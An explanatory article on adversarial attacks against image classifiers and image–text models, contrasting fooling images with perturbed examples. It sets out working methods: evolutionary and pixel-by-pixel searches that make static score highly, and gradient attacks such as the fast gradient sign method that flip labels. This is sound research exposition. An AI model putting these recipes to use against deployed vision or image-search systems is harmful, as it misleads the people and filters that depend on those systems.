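# Fooling Images and Perturbed Adversarial Examples: How They Differ and What They Show About Machine Vision

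## What are fooling images and perturbed adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows. Fooling images and perturbed adversarial examples are two kinds of picture that researchers make to get such a program to give a wrong name. Both became known in 2013 and 2014, when classifiers built from neural networks had begun to match people's scores on some standard tests. They have contributed to a debate about how closely these networks resemble human vision.

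One fooling image is a square of coloured static, like the screen of an untuned television, that a well-known network labels "robin". For *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people this image and seven others like it. All eight came from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), which introduced the name "fooling images". Nguyen and his colleagues produced the images with an evolutionary search, and those they chose to display scored at least 99.6 per cent confidence.

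In the best-known perturbed adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the network's label changed to "gibbon". They computed the pattern from the network's parameters. The original and altered photographs look identical to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small for an ordinary image file to store, because an 8-bit file rounds away anything smaller than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest.

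### From pixels to a label

Both examples fooled a convolutional neural network (CNN), which takes a grid of numbers as input. A small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, and a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is 196,608. The network passes small filters over this grid, each itself a grid of perhaps three by three numbers. At each position, the network multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Because the network applies the same filter everywhere, an edge produces the same response in the top corner as in the middle.

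The sums form new grids, and the next layer applies its own filters to those, so later layers respond to combinations of what earlier layers detected. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes the hidden layers as representing an object through its edges, fabrics and structures. The filters are learned rather than written by hand. Training adjusts them over many labelled pictures until the right label usually scores highest.

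The final layer produces one score for each label. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a last step called softmax turns them into shares that sum to 1. If label *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its share is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The share that a label receives is the network's confidence in it. If a toy network scores a picture 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for car, softmax gives shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A picture with scores of −5, −8 and −9 gets exactly the same shares, because only the gaps between scores affect the result. Confidence therefore measures how far one label's score is above the others. It does not show whether that label fits well or only a little less badly than the rest. In a network with a thousand labels, a score about 11.5 points above all the others is enough for a confidence of 99 per cent.

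The list of labels is also fixed in advance, and in a standard network it has no entry for "none of these". Since the shares must sum to 1, even a blank picture gets a share for every label. The closest the network can come to abstaining is to spread its confidence evenly, for example by giving a tenth to each of ten labels. Goodfellow and colleagues would want it to do this with a degenerate input. They connect fooling images to the older idea of a "rubbish class", meaning inputs that a person would place in none of the available categories. The traditional remedy was to give the classifier an extra output for such inputs.

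Most of the pictures in this research come from two datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, small and grey, with ten labels. ImageNet, in the 2012 version that Nguyen and colleagues used, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with cats and dogs heavily over-represented. Nguyen and colleagues used a pre-trained network for each dataset. LeNet, on MNIST, had an error rate of 0.94 per cent. AlexNet, on ImageNet, put the wrong label first for 42.6 per cent of pictures, which is relevant to claims of "near-human" performance. GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, had an error rate of 31.3 per cent in the same paper.

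### How the two kinds differ

A fooling image is an image in which people recognise no object but to which a network gives one label with high confidence. It starts as noise, a blank image, or a simple pattern generated by a formula. Its maker can change it by any amount because it doesn't have to resemble an original.

A perturbed adversarial example is a real picture that the network labels correctly, changed slightly so that the network mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) explain in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a tiny change does not normally alter what a picture shows, so a network that recognises objects well would be expected to keep its label.

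*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes three common ways to measure how small a perturbation is. The first is the number of pixels that differ. The second is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two pictures, with each picture treated as a list of coordinates. The third is the largest change to any single pixel, and a limit on this change is called the perturbation bound, written epsilon. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit shift by 0.1, the count is 784, the straight-line distance is 2.8 and the largest change is 0.1. If a single pixel changes from black to white, all three measures equal 1.

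These measures can rank the same changes very differently. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pair of different digits in MNIST, leaving out the 1s. By straight-line distance, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moved it farther than that, a distance of 4.8, even though it was still a 4. The per-pixel measure ranked the changes sensibly, with 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. This is a good reason to use epsilon, at least for digits, though Serban and colleagues treat the choice of measure as an open question.

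A perturbation with a small epsilon can still be visible. For the panda image, epsilon was 0.007 on the scale that GoogLeNet uses, about one step of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, a quarter of the whole pixel range, and argued that this was acceptable because people could still read the digits easily.

The two kinds of image also produce different types of error. Yuan and colleagues class an unrecognisable image with a confident label as a false positive, since the network detects an object that is not there, and most perturbed images as false negatives, since the network misses an object that is there. These terms fit less neatly when there are more than two labels, because the altered panda is a false negative for "panda" and also a false positive for "gibbon". A clearer difference is that the list of labels includes a correct one for the panda picture but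 none for the static.

| | Fooling image | Perturbed adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Noise, a blank or a generated pattern | A real picture that the network labels correctly |
| Size of change | No limit | Small by a stated measure, often a bound per pixel |
| What people see | No object they recognise | The original object |
| What the network should do | Spread its confidence over all labels | Keep its label |
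| Type of error | It accepts what it should reject (false positive) | It separates what it should treat as the same (false negative) |
| Example | Static labelled "robin" | Panda labelled "gibbon" |

Protecting a classifier against one error does not protect it against the other. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) illustrates this with an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation could change that label, but the classifier would accept any static. The same paper describes attacks that fit neither column of the table. They start from a real picture, as a perturbation does, but alter it so much that it no longer belongs to its class, while the network's label stays the same. The starting point and the type of error therefore usually go together, but they don't have to.

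### An unsettled definition

Whether a fooling image counts as an "adversarial example" depends on the definition. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for test images with an imperceptible change chosen to cause an error, which excludes a fooling image that looks like static. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write their paper, later preferred a much wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a modern classifier tagged only as "material". He had looked for an unusual setting for the apple but had not altered the photograph.

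Goodfellow's version of the definition makes two further changes. An image can be adversarial even if the attempt to cause a mistake fails, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition. A mistake is also defined as a departure from the correct answer, regardless of what people see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives a reason for the second change, which is that nobody could ever make an adversarial example for humans if a mistake meant departing from the human answer. Zhou and Firestone lean the other way. They note that part of what makes an image adversarial is the assumption that a person would not label it as the machine does, and they add that the definition is "not yet fully settled".

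Usage has stayed mixed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts the wide meaning and notes that recent work had mostly used the narrow one, while *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately returns to the original meaning. Yuan and colleagues call small perturbation a fundamental premise in their survey but also include unrecognisable images.

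Recent work still differs on whether an adversarial example must be close to the original image. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute NIST, uses the phrase "modified testing sample" and sets no limit on the modification. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls the bounded definition the most intuitive and widely accepted, but notes an odd consequence of it. Because closeness runs in both directions, the original picture could equally be called the adversarial neighbour of the altered one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still explains the idea with a panda and a near-identical copy.

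The word "perturbed" is also used loosely, and can cover changes that anyone can see. The perturbed images that Zhou and Firestone collected include handwritten digits with up to 14 per cent of their pixels altered, and photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, which makes the network label a daisy "jaguar". They also include computer models of solid objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that the network labels "power drill" from several angles. As with the panda, a person still recognises the original object in these images, but the network's label has changed.

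### The claims at stake

People argue over these pictures because of three claims about CNNs that the pictures seem to threaten.

One claim is that human-level accuracy means human-like recognition. Goodfellow dates the first human-level scores on several benchmarks to about 2013. These benchmarks take their test and training pictures from the same source, so the scores measure performance on familiar kinds of pictures. Concluding from equal scores that networks and people recognise things in a similar way goes further. If that is true, they should also roughly agree about pictures from outside the benchmark, but both kinds of adversarial image seem to be cases where they don't.

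Fooling images are the most direct challenge to another claim, that a network's confidence measures the evidence in a picture. On this reading, a confidence of 0.99 for "robin" would mean that the picture contains very strong signs of a robin. The reading is natural because, as Szegedy and colleagues explain, the usual training makes the softmax output represent a probability distribution over the labels, given the picture. But the network's confidence in a fooling image is close to the maximum even though a person can find no robin in it.

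The last claim is that CNNs are good models of the primate visual system. Besides the networks' accuracy, the evidence for this includes studies, cited by Zhou and Firestone, in which researchers used CNNs to predict the behaviour of humans and other primates, the activity of whole brain regions and even the firing of single neurons. But many have inferred from adversarial images that a network that classifies static as a robin must process pictures very differently from humans, and is therefore less useful for studying the human mind.

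## How are fooling images made, and what do they look like?

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to make recognisable pictures. Their program altered images at random, kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence in some label, and repeated this for thousands of rounds. But it mostly produced static and abstract patterns, many of which the network labelled with close to 100 per cent confidence, so a picture does not have to look like a robin to score highly for "robin".

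### A search guided by confidence

The program is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, gives each a fitness score, and makes new candidates by copying old ones with random changes. Here the candidates are images, and an image's fitness for a class is the confidence score the network gives that class. The algorithm needs only these confidence scores, not access to the network's filters.

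ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the obvious plan is a thousand separate searches. Nguyen and colleagues instead ran one search for all the classes together, using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. In its general form, a user picks some features of interest, such as the height and weight of a robot, and the algorithm stores the best design it has found for each combination. For fooling images it stores one champion per class, the image with the highest confidence so far for that class. The search runs like this:

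1. Generate a batch of random images, run them through the network, and store the best one for each class.
2. Pick one of the stored champions at random and make a copy with random changes.
3. Run the copy through the network, which gives a confidence for every class.
4. Wherever the copy's confidence is higher than the current champion's, put the copy in the champion's place.
5. Go back to step 2.

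In step 4 the copy competes in every class, including those its parent never held. Suppose the champion for "starfish" has a confidence of 0.60, and a changed copy of it scores only 0.55 for "starfish" but 0.12 for "baseball", where the champion scores 0.08. The copy doesn't replace the starfish champion, but it becomes the new baseball champion. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and cite a companion experiment in which it led to better champions than separate searches did. In the fooling-image experiments, though, Nguyen and colleagues got the same results with separate searches, so MAP-Elites saved computing time but doesn't explain the outcome.

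### Two ways to store an image

The kind of picture produced depends heavily on how the algorithm stores an image, which determines what step 2 changes. Mouret and Clune distinguish direct encodings, in which each stored number controls one independent part of the result, from indirect encodings, in which one stored number can affect many parts at once.

Nguyen and colleagues' direct encoding is a list of pixel values. For ImageNet, the list has 196,608 numbers, which give the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel. All the numbers start out random. Each time an image is copied, every number has a chance of changing, which starts at 10 per cent and halves every 1,000 generations (a generation is one round of new images). An early mutation therefore changes about 19,700 numbers, while after 15,000 generations the average mutation changes fewer than one. Because neighbouring pixels change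 independently, they don't tend towards a common colour, and the picture still looks like static.

The indirect encoding stores a formula that paints the picture. The formula is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position of a pixel, (*x*, *y*), and returns its colour. The program applies it to every position in turn. A toy CPPN for a grey picture could be

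$$v = e^{-x^2} + \sin(4\pi y)$$

where *v* is the brightness and both coordinates run from −1 to 1, with (0, 0) in the centre.

The first term depends on *x* only through its square, so it has the same value at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, which is 0.78. It falls from 1 in the middle column to 0.37 at both edges. The second term goes through a full cycle each time *y* increases by 0.5, which makes four cycles from bottom to top. The pixel at (0.5, 0.125) has a brightness of 0.78 + 1 = 1.78, and so do its mirror image at (−0.5, 0.125) and the pixel half a unit higher at (0.5, 0.625). Scaled to the range from black to white, the picture shows four identical bright bands that fade equally towards the left and right edges.

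If a mutation changes 4π to 8π, the picture has eight bands instead of four. Changing that one number in the formula changes almost every pixel. To produce the same picture, a direct encoding would need tens of thousands of pixel changes that happened to fit together.

The CPPNs in the experiments work the same way but have more parts. Each node applies a sine, a bell curve, an S-shaped curve or a straight line to its inputs. For a colour picture, the network outputs a hue, a saturation and a brightness. The search begins with CPPNs that have no intermediate nodes and adds nodes over time, so simple patterns appear first. Mutations also change the connections and their weights.

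People had already used CPPNs to evolve pictures of recognisable objects on Picbreeder, a website where visitors pick the images they like and the software breeds new ones from them. When Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these pictures through AlexNet, its first label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. These results gave good reason to expect recognisable pictures from this encoding. If a search guided by confidence ends in abstract patterns, it is not because CPPNs can't produce images that both people and networks recognise.

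### How confident the networks became

On MNIST, both encodings quickly produced fooling images. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce an image for each of the ten digits at 99.99 per cent confidence or more. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99 per cent for both encodings. The directly encoded images look like grey static, while the indirectly encoded ones contain strokes and bars but aren't recognisable as digits.

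Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set, MNIST, is small, so they also tested AlexNet, which was trained on the much larger ImageNet. They scored each image by averaging AlexNet's confidence over ten versions of it: crops from the centre and the four corners, and their mirror images.

Direct encoding did much worse here. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the thousand classes was 21.59 per cent. Yet for 45 classes, including the "robin", the search produced static that scored at least 99 per cent confidence. Indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, with many images at 99.99 per cent.

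For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence in its first label was 60.3 per cent over the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. The median was 86.7 per cent for photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7 per cent for those it got wrong. The typical indirectly encoded image therefore scored slightly higher than the typical correctly labelled photograph. Rejecting every image below 88 per cent would discard more than half of the correctly labelled photographs and still admit about half of the evolved champions. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, since only the champions were selected by a long search.

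Fooling images for dogs and cats, which are over-represented in the training data, received low confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network had learned from more pictures of dogs and cats, which may have made it harder to fool about them. Alternatively, it may have been hard to find a pattern that fits one breed without also fitting similar breeds. Softmax makes this second problem severe, because two breeds with equal scores must share the confidence, so neither can get more than 50 per cent. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

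### Traces of the class

Many of the indirectly encoded images contain a feature typical of the class they are labelled as. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for 3 and 8 resemble each other, perhaps because an 8 is roughly a 3 joined to its mirror image.

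These traces make sense because the search rewards confidence, which rises when a picture contains something that sets the class apart from other classes. Red stitching does this for a baseball, but roundness does not help much, since oranges and globes are round too. The fitness score does not require a picture to have all of a baseball's usual features, or to have them in the right arrangement.

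Many of the images also repeat one element. This could be just a by-product of CPPNs, which produce repetition easily. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand and ran the images through the network again. The network's confidence fell slightly for many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, because a network that had learned the structure should be less confident about an object with far too many buttons. The small drop limits this argument, since most of the confidence came from what remained. The test also does not show how the network would treat a single element in the right or wrong place.

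The images also varied far more than the researchers had expected. The search could have produced a thousand near-identical images, each adjusted slightly for its own class, since Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that an invisible change can switch a label. Within a single run, related classes often got similar images, with one pattern for three kinds of lizard and another for three kinds of small fluffy dog. A second run produced different patterns for the same lizards and dogs. Each class evidently has many features that can raise its score, and a search uses whichever it finds first.

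Fooling images vary in how recognisable they are. Some indirectly encoded images resemble their class, especially to someone who already knows the label. Nguyen and colleagues' examples include a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. They also entered a selection of the images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5 per cent of its entries. The jury admitted the selection and gave it an award.

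### Following the gradient

An attacker who knows the network's parameters can calculate which changes to the image will help instead of guessing. The gradient of a class's confidence with respect to the image gives how fast the confidence would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. Gradient ascent computes this gradient, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeats.

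Nguyen and colleagues adapted this technique from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who had used it to picture what a network had learned about a class. Nguyen's team started from the average ImageNet image with a little random noise added, and kept adjusting it until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99 per cent. The resulting images are also mostly unrecognisable, but they look different from both kinds of evolved image.

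Searching for high confidence alone led away from recognisable pictures, so the researchers made the images easier to recognise by adding a constraint that favours smooth images with moderate pixel values. This is known as regularisation. One version shrinks all the pixel values slightly towards the average image at each step, so that only persistent changes survive. With this constraint, the average confidence was 98.6 per cent. Another version also blurs the image after each step. Stronger blurring made some images clearer still, but many classes never reached 99 per cent confidence.

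Gradients can also turn a photograph into something like a fooling image. The method in Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) makes a large change to the image while aiming to preserve its label, whereas the usual perturbation is a small change meant to alter the label. Each step adjusts the pixels to keep the network's confidence in the correct class high and, if the image is still too close to the original, moves it farther away.

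Borji tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the largest setting, the straight-line distance from the original was about 16, or a typical change of 0.29 in every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The objects become coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label with about 100 per cent confidence. A small vision transformer and a large network trained on ImageNet gave the same result. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85 per cent for the untouched photographs to 8 per cent at the largest change, where participants chose "cannot tell" 83 per cent of the time. They made only 12 judgements at that level, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the fall is too large to be due to chance. The finished image is unrecognisable and confidently labelled, like a fooling image, and differs mainly in that it began as a photograph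 that the label correctly described.

### A simpler search and newer networks

AlexNet and LeNet are old networks, and better ones might have been harder to fool. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, therefore repeated both evolutionary methods on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and combines information from all the patches at every layer.

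With the original settings on AlexNet, median confidences were 90.81 per cent for indirect encoding and 25.89 per cent for direct encoding, close to the 2014 figures. A longer direct-encoding search, which tested 50,000 images per class instead of 8,000, raised the median on AlexNet to 99.91 per cent. Static can therefore fool a network trained on ImageNet for nearly all classes if the search is long enough, whereas the earlier result had suggested that it worked well for only 45.

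SPOOF, short for Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling, is also the name of the paper's own method, which is much simpler. It keeps only one image per class, with no population or champions to compare. The image starts entirely black. At each step the program picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, and tries a random value there. It keeps the new value if the confidence in the target class rises and otherwise restores the old one. The program takes 50,000 steps for each class. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the program never tries changing most of them.

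The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, across the thousand ImageNet classes. The column headings show the number of images tested per class.

| Network | Indirect (2,000) | Indirect (50,000) | Direct (8,000) | Direct (50,000) | SPOOF (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 | 99.15 | 25.89 | 99.91 | 96.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 | 81.82 | 28.67 | 79.51 | 98.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 | 92.41 | 95.08 | 99.49 | 99.61 |

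SPOOF reached its scores by changing a median of 2.35 per cent of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.62 per cent for ViT-B/16. The images are black with a few scattered coloured specks, without the stitching and buttons of the indirectly encoded images or the dense static of the directly encoded ones. An earlier method for making such sparse images, by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, worked on smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet. On MNIST, SPOOF brought LeNet to 99.68 per cent by changing about a fifth of the pixels (roughly 165 of 784). For AlexNet, SPOOF took 12 minutes to cover all thousand classes, while the longer indirect search took almost 74 hours.

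SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.42 per cent on AlexNet and 79.53 per cent on ResNet-50, far below the medians, so a minority of classes must have scored very low. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41 per cent, and the method succeeded for every class. This transformer, the most modern of the three networks, was also the easiest to fool with direct encoding. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the two evolutionary methods. Resistance to fooling therefore did not improve steadily with newer designs. Because the three networks differ in many respects, the experiment cannot identify which feature of the transformer makes it so vulnerable.

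Gupta and colleagues also varied the starting canvas. A white canvas worked nearly as well as a black one but took somewhat longer, and random static was the hardest to start from. A plain background may help because the few specks are almost the only thing in the picture. When they retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images, SPOOF still succeeded but needed more steps.

### Models that match images with text

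Many current systems have no fixed list of labels. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), the best-known of these, has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training brings the vector of a picture close to that of its caption. The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A program can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a robin", or search a collection of pictures for the best match to a phrase.

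The cosine score is not a confidence. It doesn't come from softmax, so the scores of different captions need not sum to 1, and one picture can score highly for all of them. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, exploited this by making single images that fit many captions at once. For a set of captions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, they looked for the image *x* that achieves

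$$\max_x \; \min_k \; s(x, c_k)$$

where *s* is the cosine score. Maximising the smallest score prevents the search from doing very well on a few captions and neglecting the rest.

Three methods produced fooling images for CLIP. The first takes gradient steps from random noise and produces an unrecognisable image. The second uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the input of a ready-made image generator based on CLIP's scores, so it needs no access to CLIP's parameters. The third starts from an existing picture and changes each pixel value by up to 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The result still looks like the original picture, apart from some unnatural patterns, but is unrelated to the captions it was made to match. This method worked poorly when the limit was 10 or lower.

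One test scored images against the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. Each real painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title, which is normal for a good match in CLIP, and random noise stayed below 0.2. The image made by gradient steps from noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, so by CLIP's measure it matched each title better than the real painting did. The altered picture scored between 0.45 and 0.49, and the evolved image between 0.32 and 0.38.

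For 25 ImageNet classes, a single image outscored between 97.92 and 99.92 per cent of the real photographs in those classes, depending on the method. It also outscored most photographs in the 975 classes that were not search targets, probably because many of those classes are related to the 25 targets. The altered-picture method also worked on BLIP and SigLIP, two later image–text models.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the high scores to the modality gap, the separation of image vectors and text vectors into different regions in these models. Because of this gap, even a perfect photograph scores only about 0.3 with its caption, which leaves a lot of room for images unlike any photograph to score higher. As evidence, they shifted the two sets of vectors towards each other. The image made by gradient steps from noise had outscored 99.92 per cent of photographs before the shift, but outscored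 only 3.2 per cent after it. However, a new image made against the shifted model still outscored 63.2 per cent, so the gap seems to account for only part of the weakness.

The most recent test combines this kind of model with SPOOF's one-value-at-a-time search. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas and kept each change that raised the cosine score for a chosen caption. They counted an image as a success if it matched that caption better than any of 999 others. On OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, they succeeded for 94.1 per cent of the ImageNet captions after changing 0.29 per cent of the colour values, or about 440 of 150,528. The images scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. The success rate was 87.6 per cent with longer captions, which people had written for photographs in the Flickr30k dataset.

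Fooling images can also be made for models trained without captions. DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learns from images without labels or text. The SPOOK search aimed for the average vector of 50 real photographs of a class, and the resulting image was closer to that class than to any other in 85.8 per cent of cases. The rate was 96.5 per cent for a smaller version of DINOv3 and 72.5 per cent for a larger one. Larger models may therefore be somewhat harder to fool, at least with a search of this length.

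As a control, Gupta and colleagues scattered the same number of specks at random, and the success rate fell to 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. So the model responds only to carefully chosen arrangements of specks. In a second control, they gradually blended each SPOOK image into a real photograph of its class. The score dropped sharply along the way and recovered only near the photograph, whereas it should have stayed high if the specks were a faint version of what the photograph contains.

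These nearly blank images are fragile. In a sample of 64 ImageNet captions, saving the image as an ordinary JPEG file reduced the success rate on OpenCLIP from 93.8 to 14.1 per cent, and trimming the edges by a tenth reduced it to 4.7 per cent. The evolved images of 2014 had to be more robust to trimming because Nguyen and colleagues averaged each score over crops from different parts of the picture. A SPOOK image only has to work with its exact pixel values, which is enough to mislead an image search that accepts files unaltered.

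## How can a small change to a picture change its label?

Making a perturbed adversarial example requires changing a picture's label while leaving the picture almost unchanged. The methods differ in how they balance these aims and in how they define a small change.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the task as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original picture, as a list of *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, let *l* be the target class, and let *f* be the function that gives the network's label. They looked for the change *r* that solves

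$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. The first condition requires the network to give the target label. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is a valid image.

The condition on the label is awkward for a search, because a change that is nearly large enough leaves the label exactly as it was and gives no hint that it came close. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target class, a number that falls smoothly as the network's confidence in that class rises. The new problem is

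$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The constant *c* controls how strongly the optimization penalizes changes to the picture. If *c* is too high, the best *r* is too small to change the label, and if it is too low, *r* changes the label but is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem for a range of values and describe looking for the smallest *c* that works. But *c* multiplies the size of the change here, so the smallest change should come from the largest *c* that still produces the target label.

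For each value they used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows the gradient and uses the last few steps to estimate how the gradient is changing. It would find the true minimum if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the method finds a small change without proving that it is the smallest. It still succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied.

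They measured the size of a change by its distortion,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}}$$

where *x*′ is the altered picture and *n* is the number of pixel values. This is the straight-line distance divided by √*n*, and it gives the typical change per value, so it allows comparisons between pictures of different sizes. For AlexNet the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065, less than two steps of an 8-bit image. The researchers displayed a random selection of these pictures, and AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich".

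An experiment on MNIST compared tailored changes with random noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51 per cent still got the right label. Tailored changes with a distortion of about 0.06 left no correct labels for both a simple linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers. On a 28 by 28 picture, a distortion of 0.06 is a straight-line distance of about 1.7, well below the 2.83 that separates the closest 4 and 9 in the dataset.

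Random noise of a similar size has almost no effect. One small network made no errors on its training digits under random noise of 0.1, but tailored noise averaging 0.058 made it misclassify all of them. None of these MNIST networks was convolutional, so the paper's only evidence about CNNs is the AlexNet result.

### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS is slow, because it has to solve a new optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss *J* for the correct label *y*, which rises as the network's confidence in that label falls. Close to the original picture, *J* behaves roughly like a straight line, so a change *η* raises it by about

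$$\sum_i \eta_i \, g_i$$

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of *J* for pixel *i*. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Each term is then largest if the pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. For the whole picture, this gives

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters. The attacker needs to compute the gradient only once.

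A toy classifier with four pixels shows the step in full. It multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −1, 1, −1), adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) the score is

$$2(0.6) - 0.4 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.8$$

so the label is "cat". The loss for "cat" rises as the score falls. To raise it, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. With ε = 0.2, the new image is (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7), and its score is

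$$2(0.4) - 0.6 + 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.2$$

The label is now "dog". Of the 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.2 each, only this one changes the label. Brightening all four, for example, raises the score to 1.0. With thousands of pixels, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score, so ε can be far smaller.

The best perturbation in the toy example also depends on how its size is measured. With a limit per pixel, the smallest ε that brings the score down to zero is 0.16, and all four pixels move by that amount. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the straight-line distance. By that measure, the best change is proportional to the weights, so the first pixel moves by 0.23 and the others by 0.11. The distance is slightly shorter (0.30 instead of 0.32), but the largest change to a single pixel is greater.

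For a linear classifier like this one, the fast method is exact, meaning that no other change within the same limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and the fast method raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. A person looking at the pattern the method added would not recognise any connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

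For a network with hidden layers, the straight line is only an approximation, but it is close enough to produce many errors. On all ten digits, again at ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers mislabelled 99.9 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A more capable maxout network, whose hidden units each pass on the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled slightly fewer, 89.4 per cent, but with a much higher average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15 per cent of the altered images at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6 per cent in the wrong labels.

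One such step, with ε = 0.007, produced the altered panda. The formula moves the picture away from the correct label without aiming for any particular other class, and the new label happened to be "gibbon".

### Many small steps

A single large step relies on the gradient at the original picture, which may point the wrong way farther from that picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore took many small steps in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), computing a new gradient after each. If a step moved a pixel more than ε from its original value, they moved it back to the limit. They changed each pixel by 1 per step on a scale of 0 to 255, and took 20 steps when ε was 16.

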